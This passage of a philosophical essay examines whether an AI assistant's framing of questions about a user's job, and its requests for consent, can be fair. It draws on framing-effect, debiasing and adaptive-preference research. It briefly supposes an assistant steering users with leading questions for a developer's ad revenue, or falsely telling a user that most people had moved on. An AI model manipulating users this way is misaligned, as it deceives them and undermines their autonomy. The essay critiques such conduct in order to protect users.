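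Sunstein took up a related problem together with L. A. Paul, a philosopher known for her work on transformative experiences. These are experiences, such as becoming a parent, that people cannot properly imagine beforehand and that may change what they value. Someone can therefore sincerely give opposite verdicts before and after such an experience, and "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify which verdict to use.

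Few questions change a person as much as having a baby does, but (D) might still change the user a little, since she may now judge every job partly by how many people would depend on her. That alone isn't a good reason to dismiss her later verdict, because (D) was supposed to give her a new consideration. A sensible check is whether she can support the verdict with something that didn't come from the question, such as the better-paid job she turned down before the assistant asked her anything. If she can only say that she sees things differently now, her approval counts for less.

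### What reflection has to include

Chwang suggests that consent counts when it comes from a calm, rational, unhurried adult, but judging a frame requires somewhat more.

Straight after the conversation she knows how (D) felt, but she hasn't yet compared it with an ordinary Tuesday at work. A few weeks would let her do that. After several years she would know more about how things turned out, but she might barely remember the question, and her feelings about the outcome could easily displace her view of the question. Rereading the exchange would help her remember it. To keep the outcome from swaying her, she could ask herself whether (A) would still seem a fair question if the new job had gone badly.

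The user also needs another frame to compare with (A). If she remembers only (A), she will tend to compare it with no conversation at all, and almost any friendly question seems better than that. She should see (A) beside (B) or (C), "What are you weighing?", and consider how she might have answered the other question. "The mortgage" answers (A), but (B) might have led her to mention a manager who was about to retire.

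Finally, she has to be free to disapprove. She is less free if the assistant sounds wounded, or if she thinks that criticism will make it less helpful. She may also feel that criticising the question means admitting that she was wrong to resign. An asker can remove some of this pressure by separating the two judgments and making a negative answer easy to give. For (A), the request might be:

> "In March I asked what was stopping you from leaving, which assumed you wanted to leave. I could have asked what would make the job worth staying in. Whatever you think of how things turned out, was my question fair? I'd like to know if it wasn't."

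She might say the question was fair, or that it was pushy but she doesn't mind, or that she has wondered ever since what would have happened if the assistant had asked the other question. If she doesn't reply, the assistant still has only its prediction of what she would have said.

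## Does the wording of the consent request decide the consent?

When the assistant sought consent to ask (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?", it told the user what (A) assumes and finished with "Which would you prefer?" That request was also a question, so it had a frame. It offered three options: (A), a question about how the job has been lately, and dropping the subject. It left out (B), "What would make it worth staying?" It also put (A) first and assumed that she had a preference. If she chose (A), the way the assistant asked may have been part of the reason.

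Requiring prior consent may lead to a regress, because the request for consent has a frame of its own. If an asker needs consent before imposing a frame, the assistant must first ask whether it may put the choice to the person in this way. That question also has a frame and needs its own request, and so on, so anyone who followed the rule strictly could never ask a first question.

The regress is easy to stop if we treat it as a problem about permission. Trivial questions don't need consent, and "Which would you prefer?" is close to trivial. The regress also never starts if the user asks, unprompted, for help working out what is holding her back.

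The request's influence on her answer is a harder problem, because an assistant can be perfectly entitled to make a request whose wording decides the outcome. Suppose it could truthfully say either of these:

- "I'd like to ask what is stopping you from leaving, which assumes that you want to leave. Nine in ten people are comfortable with that question. Shall I ask it?"
- "I'd like to ask what is stopping you from leaving, which assumes that you want to leave. One in ten people are uncomfortable with that question. Shall I ask it?"

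As long as everyone is either comfortable or uncomfortable, both requests give her the same information about the same question. She might still agree to the nine-in-ten request when she would have refused the one-in-ten request. It is then unclear whether she has consented to (A).

### Whether a reversible yes counts

Medical ethicists have argued about the same problem in patients who would accept an operation described as having 90% survival but refuse it if described as having 10% mortality. In 2011 the philosopher Jason Hanna argued that such a patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the doctor may operate. In the central step, which Director quotes in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, both descriptions are morally relevant, and the patient consents under one but is disposed to refuse under the other, so she seems both to have given up her right and to have kept it. Hanna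 finds it hard to believe that an act's permissibility could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked".

If Hanna is right, a user's agreement to the nine-in-ten request does not justify (A) when she would have refused the one-in-ten request. The assistant would need another justification, such as that (A) will help her.

Shlomo Cohen thinks that doctors may use framing when it benefits their patients. According to Chwang, Cohen borrows the idea that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and describing an operation as having "90% survival" is neither a threat nor a lie. Cohen adds that the patient's consent is her actual preference, whereas her refusal under another wording is only hypothetical. Chwang replies that people can exploit irrationality without coercing or deceiving anyone. For example, someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable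 mood to have sex with them does not have valid consent. Consent can also be actual without being valid, as when a patient agrees to an operation knowing nothing about its risks.

Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that a tendency to reverse one's choice by itself invalidates consent. But he allows that one of two logically equivalent descriptions may be less informative or less well understood. If patients misunderstand "10% mortality", for example, that description may not be adequate on its own. A reversal could then be a sign of misunderstanding, which everyone agrees can spoil consent. Similarly, if a user hears "nine in ten people are comfortable" as encouragement to say yes, as she might, the two requests tell her different things even though their statistics match.

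Director defends reversible consent more broadly, arguing that people consent for trivial reasons all the time. Someone may agree to sex because of a new partner's cologne, or buy a couch because the salesperson said that 90% last over five years rather than that 10% don't. If a customer orders the salad special but would have ordered the steak special had the waiter mentioned it, the waiter should still bring the salad. Competent adults are entitled to make inconsistent choices, and Director thinks that Hanna's view would license paternalism towards anyone who makes them.

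The salad example shows that an order can stand even if the customer has a complaint about how the waiter got it, for instance that the waiter didn't mention the steak because the kitchen had too much lettuce. A user's agreement to (A) might likewise be valid even though the assistant chose the wording unfairly. The example isn't quite a framing effect, though, since salad and steak are different meals and the customer didn't know about the steak.

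Director also argues that framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to describe the operation somehow, so if every description is manipulative, the doctor may as well choose the one that steers the patient towards what she wants. This argument works poorly for consent requests because it relies on the doctor having some idea of what the patient wants. The assistant asks for permission to assume that the user wants to leave because it doesn't know whether that is true.

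Chwang takes a position between Hanna's and Cohen's. Framing doesn't invalidate consent to buying a bicycle, nor does ignorance of how often cyclists are injured. But ignorance of the risks can invalidate consent to surgery, and Chwang argues that framing can too. Patients have a lot at stake and can't easily find and assess medical information for themselves. Reasoning inconsistently also makes a choice less autonomous, just as missing facts do. Director replies that buying a house also involves high stakes and sellers who know more than the buyer. Estate agents very likely use framing when they discuss loans, but people don't usually think this invalidates the sale.

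Leaving a job is a serious decision, though the user knows far more about her job than the assistant does. She probably doesn't know which wording gets more people to agree, and the assistant's developer may well know. Her consent also has a different purpose from a house buyer's. The buyer wants a house, and gets one whatever the agent said about the loan. The user is asked for permission so that she has a say over the frame. If the developer could turn her yes into a no by swapping one sentence, she hasn't had much say. So even if Director is right that her consent is valid, it does little to justify (A).

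### Consent that would survive another wording

Chwang rejects three of the ways an asker might try to solve this problem. The first is to appeal to hypothetical consent, by claiming that the user would have agreed if she had been immune to framing. It is hard to know whether that's true, and it replaces her decision with a claim about her. Chwang allows that hypothetical consent may have a role in emergencies, when there is no time to ask, but a conversation about work is rarely an emergency.

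Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favour another approach, which is to disclose every relevant frame. The assistant could say that nine in ten people are comfortable with the question and one in ten are uncomfortable. But people may stick with whichever description comes first, so the order becomes a new frame. Chwang also points out that a patient who is pessimistic by nature might become too optimistic, by her own standards, when she hears the word "survival".

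The asker could instead look for a neutral frame. A doctor might show the prognosis as a pie chart to avoid the words "survival" and "mortality". But a patient who pays more attention to red than to blue might consent when survival is red and refuse when mortality is red, and neither chart is more neutral than the other. People also differ in how much they actually mind losses, so Chwang doubts that any single presentation could reveal everyone's genuine preference.

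Chwang's own solution is to remove the framing effect so that consent is frame-invariant, meaning that the person would still have consented if the asker had used any alternative frame. Like the appeal to hypothetical consent, this involves asking what someone would have said in other circumstances. But here the user has actually consented, and the hypothetical is used only to check whether the wording made the difference. If she would also have agreed to the one-in-ten request, the wording did not decide her consent.

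Chwang suggests explaining to people how framing works. The assistant might say, "I told you that nine in ten people are comfortable with this question. That also means one in ten aren't, and people sometimes answer differently depending on which they hear." He expects a thorough explanation to work better than a brief one, but thinks the choice of method should be settled by experiment.

### How many people would have agreed either way

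Suppose that 80% of users would agree to the nine-in-ten request and 55% would agree to the one-in-ten request. Then between 35% and 55% would agree to both. Out of 100 users, 20 would refuse the nine-in-ten request and 45 would refuse the one-in-ten request. If no user would refuse both, 65 would refuse at least one, and the other 35 would agree to both. If all 20 are among the 45, then 45 would refuse at least one, and the other 55 would agree to both.

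| Out of 100 users | Least overlap between refusals | Most overlap between refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to both requests | 35 | 55 |
| Agree only to nine-in-ten | 45 | 25 |
| Agree only to one-in-ten | 20 | 0 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 20 |

If a share *a* of people would agree to one wording and a share *b* to another, the share who would agree to both is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

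An assistant that used the nine-in-ten request would get 80 agreements, of which 35 to 55 would be frame-invariant. The other 25 to 45 people, or 31% to 56% of those who agreed, would have said no to the other wording. The assistant couldn't tell which people these were, because everyone who agreed gave the same answer.

The one-in-ten request would do better in this respect. It would get only 55 agreements, but between 35 and 55 of them (64% to 100%) would be frame-invariant. It might put off people who would have been glad to discuss (A), but that seems acceptable when refusing only means getting a different question. An assistant that has to choose one wording should therefore lean towards the less persuasive one.

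These figures cover only two wordings, but Chwang's condition covers every alternative. Suppose 60% of users would agree to a third wording. There would then be 20 + 45 + 40 = 105 refusals per 100 users, so every user might refuse at least one of the three wordings. The guaranteed minimum of frame-invariant consent would fall from 35% to zero. If the condition included rude or baffling requests, almost nobody's consent would pass, so it has to be limited to reasonable wordings.

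### Experiments on removing framing effects

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested whether thinking harder stops wording from changing people's choices. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates decision problems from a set of seven, and each student saw only one version of any problem. One problem described a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. In one version, students chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other version described the same options as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Of the students who read about lives saved, 28% took the gamble, compared with 68% of those who read about deaths.

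Half the students had to give reasons for their choices, and all of them completed a questionnaire measuring how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Neither giving reasons nor enjoying thought reliably reduced the framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir examined 28 interactions and found only one that was significant. On a choice between surgery and radiation, framing affected the students who gave reasons but had no significant effect on the others. That result could easily be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that an assistant would reduce framing effects by telling its user to think carefully before agreeing.

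In a second experiment, 292 students answered both versions of two problems. They answered the two versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, and 72% chose the same option both times. Students who enjoyed thinking were more consistent than the rest, at 79% against 65%. But on the version they saw first, 25% of students took the gamble when they read about lives saved and 57% when they read about deaths, and those who enjoyed thinking were just as susceptible as the rest. Sampling error aside, that gap means the first frame would change the choice of at least 32% of people, yet only 28% contradicted themselves. Some students must therefore have been swayed by the first version and then stuck to their answer, so the 72% figure isn't evidence that most people's choices are frame-invariant.

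An assistant can't establish that consent is independent of the request's wording by asking twice. A user who agrees to the nine-in-ten request may agree to the one-in-ten request a minute later to be consistent.

The same experiment also shows why the upper bound of 69% is probably too generous. To reach it, nobody could refuse the nine-in-ten request and accept the one-in-ten request. But a quarter of the students who switched on the disease problem switched in the unexpected direction. If the same were true of the users in the constructed example, 37.5 out of 100 would agree only to the nine-in-ten request and 12.5 only to the one-in-ten request. That leaves 42.5 who would agree to both, or 53% of the 80 who said yes. (Some of the students' switching may have been ordinary indecision, so this is only an illustration.)

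More specific instructions have worked better. Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, gave 136 older and 136 younger adults 48 hypothetical choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. They told half the participants to "think like a scientist" and the other half to think like a gambler and follow their gut feelings. The table shows the average share of choices in which participants chose the gamble.

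| Group and instruction | Choices worded as gains | Choices worded as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, gambler | 43% | 52% |
| Younger, scientist | 45% | 45% |
| Older, gambler | 39% | 53% |
| Older, scientist | 48% | 47% |

The difference between gains and losses almost disappears among the people told to think like scientists. Chwang cites this study as a sign that even a cursory instruction helps. But every group received instructions, so the scientist instruction may have reduced the framing effect or the gambler instruction may have increased it. Equal averages also don't show that each person was consistent. The younger adults told to think like scientists could have averaged 45% for both gains and losses even if many of them switched in opposite directions.

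In another experiment, Thomas and Millar had 240 people do short tasks between blocks of similar choices. Older adults who had to remember earlier sums took the risk 32% of the time for gains and 62% for losses. Those who did multiplication problems instead took it 43% and 46% of the time. This suggests that practising the relevant calculation can reduce the framing effect, although the memory task may have increased it by tiring or distracting people. It's also unclear what the equivalent practice would be for a user deciding whether to discuss her job.

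Listing advantages and disadvantages transfers more easily. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) gave 102 undergraduates three hypothetical treatment decisions. Some listed the pros and cons of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three decisions, and the group that made lists showed none in those two. This is promising, but the groups were so small that a modest framing effect could have gone undetected.

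A related study had worse results for older adults. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, presented lung cancer treatments in three formats and gave some participants a debiasing questionnaire. Younger adults showed framing effects in two formats without the questionnaire and in none with it. Older adults showed an effect in one format without the questionnaire and in two with it. A method that works on students may therefore not work on everyone who uses an assistant.

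Later work doesn't settle the matter. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) reports that framing effects are smaller when people have to deliberate, but its example is the study by Almashat and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, note that research linking a deliberate thinking style to less framing has tended to find small effects. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, report success with teaching statistics, but that is a lot to require of someone before a conversation about her job.

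None of this directly tests Chwang's suggestion of explaining the framing effect to the person it might influence. Director is pessimistic about it and quotes the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that educating people about their biases gets rid of them. For now, asking a user to list what she might like and dislike about discussing (A) has better support than explaining framing to her. But making the list would take far longer than asking (A), so it makes sense only when a lot depends on the answer.

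### Whether the regress stops

Removing a framing effect could start a regress. Chwang imagines a patient who consents under every frame when told to think like a scientist, but refuses under every frame when told to think like an insurance agent. Her consent would depend on the method of debiasing. He replies that there is no evidence this happens, and that if it did, doctors could explain the second bias as they had explained the first.

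The second explanation might introduce a third bias. Chwang responds by returning to the comparison with ignorance. Patients don't need to learn chemistry before choosing between two drugs, because doctors have to disclose only the most important information. Similarly, doctors have to remove only the most important framing effects, and they can't be expected to know about all of them.

This convincingly answers anyone who demands perfect consent. It also helps with the consent request, because the regress matters only if each new layer of wording changes many answers. Suppose the wording of the request changes 25 answers in 100, the wording of an explanation changes five, and that of a further explanation changes one. An assistant could reasonably stop after the first explanation, but not if every layer changed 25.

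The reply is weaker on who decides when to stop. A doctor can use medical knowledge to judge which risks a patient needs to hear about, but the importance of a frame depends on how many answers it changes, which is hard to guess without trying the wordings on different people. An asker who wants a yes may also be tempted to stop as soon as it gets one.

Frame-invariance is another way to end the regress. If a user would agree to (A) under any reasonable wording of the request, she doesn't need to have approved the wording the assistant used, since it made no difference to her answer. The assistant still has to find out whether she would agree under other reasonable wordings, and the experiments suggest that this will be difficult.

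### Requests that offer or assume different things

The nine-in-ten and one-in-ten requests differ only in how they describe the same fact, but most requests differ in more than this. One version might offer the user a choice between (A) and dropping the subject, while another also offers (B). She might choose (A) from the shorter list and (B) from the longer one, which is rational if she prefers (B). A test that required the same answer to both requests would count her consent only if she ignored the option she preferred.

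In a review of public opinion research, Druckman (2001) observes that scholars use "framing effect" in different ways and concludes that citizens mostly use frames competently. Someone may change their answer simply because they have heard a relevant consideration. Chwang's argument depends on the two frames containing the same information, so it gives no reason to object to such changes.

When requests offer different options, the better remedy is to combine them. Disclosing every frame didn't help with the survival rate because both descriptions gave the same fact, so the patient had no reason to prefer one. But a user who hears about both (A) and (B) can choose between them for good reasons. The assistant should therefore include any alternative that she would plausibly want. Frame-invariance still applies to details that shouldn't matter, such as which question comes first.

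Differences in what a request assumes are more troublesome. The assistant might ask, "Shall we start with what's stopping you from leaving, or with where you'd go next?" Both options assume that she wants to leave. The assistant could reverse their order or rephrase them a dozen ways, and she might give the same answer every time without noticing the assumption. Her consent wouldn't depend on the wording, but she still wouldn't have agreed to the assumption.

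Chwang suggests in a note that even a pie chart that seems neutral between survival and mortality may presuppose that life is better than death. Changing the chart's colours would not expose that assumption. To expose an assumption, the asker has to include a wording that lacks it, such as "Would you like to talk about your job, and if so, what about it?" A user who replies that she'd like to work out what is holding her back has herself supplied the assumption that something is. If she instead describes a colleague she would miss, (A) was probably the wrong question.

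## When the frame produces its own approval

Suppose a user is asked (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?", and later calls it a fair question. She may be right, or her approval may be an adaptive endorsement, meaning that she approves only because she answered within the frame. The question assumes that she wants to leave. After naming an obstacle, she began to talk about wanting to leave, and now the assumption looks accurate.

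An adaptive endorsement can still be correct, since (A) may have been the question she needed. But she would have approved of (A) even if it weren't, so her approval gives the asker no evidence about the frame.

### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Enoch (2020) narrows the idea in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*. In his version, the preference is adaptive only if the fox persuades himself that he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could have them. It isn't adaptive if the fox settles for duller food while still believing that the grapes are sweet, or if he gives up because he has learned that the climb is dangerous.

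A good reason for not wanting grapes has to do with the grapes, but the fox's reason is that wanting them is unpleasant when he can't have them. Enoch compares this to being offered money to believe that the number of stars is even. The money is a reason to hold the belief, but it isn't evidence that it's true.

A user who has resigned can be in much the same position as the fox. Her employer has filled her old job, so she can't go back to it. Admitting that (A) pushed her toward resigning would mean admitting that she might have been happy there, so it hurts less to decide that (A) was a good question.

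Other cases are less like the fable. The fox could see the grapes, but a user who heard only (A) may never have thought of (B), "What would make it worth staying?", and so would have nothing to console herself about. She may approve of (A) simply because, as she now remembers it, she already wanted to leave. She also comes to approve of the frame that narrowed her options, whereas the fox changes his mind about the grapes.

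Enoch notes that Elster reserved the term "adaptive preference" for changes that people make unconsciously. Elster called deliberate changes "character planning" and thought them more compatible with autonomy. A user might do this by asking for (A) because she never thinks seriously about leaving unless somebody pushes her. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, make a similar distinction for AI systems. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, so it isn't enough that someone endorses the result. On the account they discuss, learning and character planning are acceptable but manipulation is not.

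### Adaptation and learning

Learning also changes people. Question (D), "Are you tired of the work, or tired of being the person everyone relies on?", taught the user to tell the two kinds of tiredness apart, and that alone doesn't discredit her approval of the question. An asker therefore needs a way to tell learning from adaptation.

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests looking at the mechanism that produced a preference. He imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and society. Spending time with the child changes how Holt sees being a parent. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because it rests on attention to what raising a child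 involves.

He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to a very risky operation because she believes that a life without work has no value, as her school, her parents and every film she has seen taught her. She was free to think for herself, but she had no access to other ways of thinking about it.

(D) works rather like Holt's experience, since it gets the user to examine her working week, which may show that (D) was wrong about her. (A) directs her attention to her mortgage, which she could study for a month without finding out whether she wants to leave. She can still learn something from (A), for instance if she finds that she could easily overcome every obstacle and yet has no wish to go, but she learns this by questioning what (A) assumed.

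### Four tests, applied to (A)

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether an attitude's history discredits it. They mostly had governments, oppression or brainwashing in mind, so each test needs some adjustment before it applies to a question.

Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) sets out a "critical theory principle", under which acceptance of a justification does not count if it was "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". A government that has drilled its citizens into accepting its rule can't cite their acceptance in its defence. Williams considers the principle sound but admits it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by".

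A question like (A) doesn't coerce anyone, but approval of it can be circular in the same way. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) reads the principle as a test for circular justification, and objects that this makes it a poor test of whether a state dominates its people. Citizens might accept a state because its power over other people has become part of their own identity, and their acceptance would be circular even though the state isn't coercing them. That may be a problem for a theory of the state, but it is an advantage when testing frames, because a user's circular approval is poor evidence even if nobody coerced her.

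Read strictly, the principle would discount any approval that the frame helped to produce, including the user's approval of (D). Aytac quotes a milder version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which applies when somebody's power is the *sole* reason a person accepts a claim. Under this version, the user's approval of (A) doesn't count if her only reason for saying "I wanted to leave" is that (A) assumed it. Her approval counts if she had been applying for other jobs since January and the assistant asked (A) in March.

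Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, takes Williams to be asking whether people who were not subject to force would still accept their rulers. The equivalent question for (A) is whether the user would approve of it if the assistant had first asked her (C), "What are you weighing?", and only then shown her (A).

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) argued in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that a change someone endorses still hasn't improved her life if the method that produced it weakened her capacity to reflect on the change's merits. Hypnosis and threats fail this test, but (A) passes easily, since a six-word question leaves the user as capable of reflection as before. But she may still never ask herself whether she wants to leave, even though she could.

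John Christman's test leaves the decision to her. As Enoch describes it, a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it after reflecting on what caused it. To apply the test to (A), the assistant could say:

> "When I asked what was stopping you, you hadn't said you wanted to leave. I assumed it, and you've talked about wanting to leave ever since."

If she replies "So that's where I got the idea", she has reason to withdraw her approval. If she shrugs, her approval passes.

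Someone who has adapted completely will be untroubled too. Enoch describes a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and wholeheartedly endorses doing so. She must count as autonomous under Christman's test, though her wholeheartedness may only show how deep the oppression goes. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, explains that people's preferences can adapt first, and then their preferences about what sort of person to be can adapt to match. A user might similarly come to want to leave, then to admire herself for facing up to it, and finally to value the blunt question that prompted these changes.

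Chwang considers a scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what he did to them. One remedy is to give more weight to what they thought before the brainwashing. This doesn't help when people had no earlier opinion, as with children who grow up in a cult, or a user who had never considered whether she wanted to leave. For such cases, Chwang asks whether the person came to approve through a process that bypassed her reasoning.

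The user may never have thought about whether she wants to leave, because (A) presupposes that she does and she went along with it. If she reasons very carefully about interest rates, (A) can still seem at first to do well on Chwang's test. It is therefore best to apply the test to the presupposition alone. Her approval passes if she stopped at some point to ask herself whether the presupposition was true.

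### Upbringing and the skilful question

Parents and schools instil the values by which children later judge them. A woman who is glad that her parents made her share her toys is judging them by the generosity they taught her. Chwang thinks normal child-rearing is plainly legitimate, and any good test should count it as such.

The strict version of Williams's test does not count the approval of a woman who was raised to be generous and now approves of generosity, because her upbringing helped to produce that approval. The milder version is more reasonable, since she can also point to the friendships that generosity has brought her. Chwang's test has trouble with early childhood, because two-year-olds don't learn to share through reasoning. Chwang admits that he has left the difference between legitimate and illegitimate routes "nebulous". Ronald Dworkin's test gives better results, because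 schooling usually strengthens people's judgment. Christman's does too, because most adults can learn where their honesty came from without wanting to give it up.

But these more forgiving tests also let through a skilful leading question, such as:

- (E) "When did you last enjoy a whole day at work?"

The user can't remember a workday she enjoyed from start to finish since the spring. She concludes that she wants to leave, and a year later she still says (E) opened her eyes. She can still reflect, she reasoned at every step, she knows how she reached her conclusion and doesn't mind, and the dull days were real. But if she had been asked "What was the best part of last week?", she might have remembered a good lunch and a grateful client, which were just as real. Few people enjoy their work all day, and she never chose that as her standard for staying.

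| Test of her approval | A good upbringing | Question (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, strict: the frame did not help to produce it | Fails, wrongly | Fails, but so does (D) |
| Williams, milder: the frame is not its sole basis | Usually passes | Passes, wrongly |
| Ronald Dworkin: her capacity to reflect is intact | Passes | Passes, wrongly |
| Christman: she would keep it on learning its history | Usually passes | Passes, wrongly |
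| Chwang: it came through her reasoning | Early years fail, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |

The tests that (E) passes all concern the user's relation to one question, but (E) is misleading because of what a different question would have brought to mind. Pettigrew's point in the Blog of the APA about access to other ways of thinking is more useful here. A decent education eventually gives people the means to criticise it. Someone whose parents teach her to be generous has no alternatives to consider at two, but she will later read about charming misers and meet people who drive a hard bargain, and she may still prefer generosity.

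The assistant could do the same for (E) by asking about the best parts of several weeks and giving her time to think about them. If she still considers (E) fair, her approval is closer to being frame-invariant and less likely to be adaptive. Enoch thinks people can make a tainted preference their own by knowingly endorsing it later, provided that their motives for endorsing it aren't tainted as well. Thinking about the best parts of her weeks helps meet that condition because it gives her considerations that (E) left out.

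A bad origin doesn't always make the result bad. Pettigrew imagines an unjust society that never criticises boys but corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The women grow up with better values than the men, and he is reluctant to say that they lack autonomy. Similarly, a developer might train an assistant to ask (A) because job advertisements bring in money. A user might still learn something true from the question, and she could soundly approve of (A) while objecting to the developer's motives.

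Pettigrew also describes a circularity that threatens any account of adaptive endorsement. A society might give people exactly the preferences it will later satisfy. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences are tainted, but on Enoch's view, whether they are tainted depends on whether the society is oppressive. The same circularity arises if a good frame is defined as one that people soundly endorse, and a sound endorsement as one given because the frame is good. So an asker needs a standard for frames that doesn't rely on approval. Two reasonable standards are whether the question's presuppositions were true when the asker posed it, and whether the frame left room for what the person would have said unprompted. (A) can fail both even if she remembers it fondly.

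### The tenth conversation

A question can't influence the consent of someone who hasn't heard it yet, but other things can. Chwang points out that brainwashing a person into consenting beforehand is no better than brainwashing her into approving afterwards. Earlier questions can also influence consent in milder ways.

Suppose the user has had nine conversations with the assistant about her job, and it asked something like (A) in each. In the tenth it makes a proper request, explaining that (A) assumes she wants to leave and offering a different question. "Of course I want to leave," she says. "Go ahead." She understands the assumption, is free to refuse, and has an alternative, so her consent seems valid. But although she consents before the tenth question, she has already been asked the other nine. If she learned from them to take it for granted that she wants to leave, she won't think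 to dispute the assumption when the assistant discloses it.

Each conversation might have only a small effect. But if an undecided user had a 5% chance of adopting the assumption in each one, about 37 out of 100 undecided users would have adopted it before their tenth conversation (1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37). The 5% is invented, and only experiments can show whether answering changes people's later judgments this much. Still, the calculation shows how prior consent could be fairly reliable in a first conversation and much less reliable in a tenth.

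The assistant could make this worse by adapting to her. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in recommender systems, where recommendations change what users do, which gradually changes what they prefer. An assistant that took each "go ahead" as evidence that she likes (A) would ask similar questions more often, and so get more of that evidence.

Enoch doesn't think adaptation alone cancels consent. He imagines a teenager who wants to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy to a career in music. If she then lets someone take her musical instruments, that person hasn't stolen them. But her consent may carry less weight if injustice shaped her preference, for example if somebody lied to her about her prospects as a musician.

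On this view, if the assistant sincerely misunderstood the user in the first nine conversations, her consent in the tenth may keep its full force. If it falsely told her that most people with her experience had already moved on, her consent counts for less, depending on how serious the lie was and how much it influenced her decision. Enoch thinks this is true whoever told the lie, though someone who doesn't know about the lie may not be at fault for relying on her consent. A new assistant with no record of the earlier conversations could easily be unaware of it.

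This may seem too lenient towards the sincere assistant, since repeating an honest mistake nine times could influence her as much as a lie would. But for Enoch, false beliefs can weaken consent as well as injustice. A user who wrongly remembers telling the assistant that she wanted to leave may be consenting because of a false belief, even though nobody deceived her.

She might also say yes without having adapted. Perhaps she would like to discuss (B), but the assistant has only offered (A) or a question about her salary, and she prefers (A). Enoch argues that choosing the best available option is not consent to having only those options. A woman may marry as a man's third wife because her community's only alternative is to stay single, but her choice doesn't excuse the community for offering her nothing else. Similarly, the user has agreed to (A) rather than the salary question, but not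 to the omission of (B). Offering (B) would solve this problem, but it would do little to help a user who has adapted, since she would probably turn it down.

None of this entitles the assistant to overrule her. Enoch stresses that a flaw in someone's consent is not in itself a reason to interfere with her, and that ignoring her choice can still deny her the final say. If she refuses (A) in the tenth conversation, the assistant can't dismiss her refusal as a product of the other nine. If she agrees, it can still remind her of what she said before it had asked her anything:

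> "When we first talked, you said you had been thinking about leaving. Now you say you want to. What changed?"

She may describe something that happened at work, such as a promotion that went to someone else. If she can point only to her conversations with the assistant, it should ask whether she wants to leave before it asks what is stopping her.

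## Experiments on how answering changes later judgment

If answering (A), "What is stopping you from leaving?", can persuade a user that she wants to leave, an experiment should be able to detect the change, but nobody seems to have run one. The closest evidence comes from studies in which an assistant questions people about a purchase, or a researcher presents an opinion they never expressed as their own and asks them to explain it.

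### Clarifying questions and unchecked answers

AI assistants increasingly ask a question or two before they carry out a request. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions before recommending a plan, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away.

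Every plan had three parts, and each part had to meet a strict requirement. In the smart lock scenario, for example, installation had to happen within a week. The assistant asked about preferences rather than these requirements, such as whether the participant would rather install the lock or have someone else do it, and the plan followed the answers. But two of the three plans each participant saw broke one requirement. Someone who preferred to install the lock herself might read a paragraph that let her do so, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

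| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though some only narrowly. Participants who answered questions were more willing to accept both correct and flawed plans. The acceptance rate was 22 percentage points higher for correct plans than for flawed ones without questions, and 24 points higher with questions. So the questions barely changed how well people distinguished correct plans from flawed ones.

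Participants accepted 60% of plans whose flaw lay in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of plans whose flaw lay elsewhere. People who answered no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance was of plans with flaws in the parts the assistant had asked about. This is what one would expect if the questions had shifted people's attention. Someone who has just decided to install the lock herself is thinking about who will install it, and may not think about when it will arrive, even though the deadline is still on her screen.

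Zheng and colleagues point out that participants may have relaxed because the paragraph suited them rather than because the assistant had asked them. When the assistant had asked about a topic, the paragraph on that topic matched the participant's own preference, while the paragraph on the remaining topic followed a preference that the computer had picked at random. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could do so by adding a group who got plans that matched their preferences without answering any questions.

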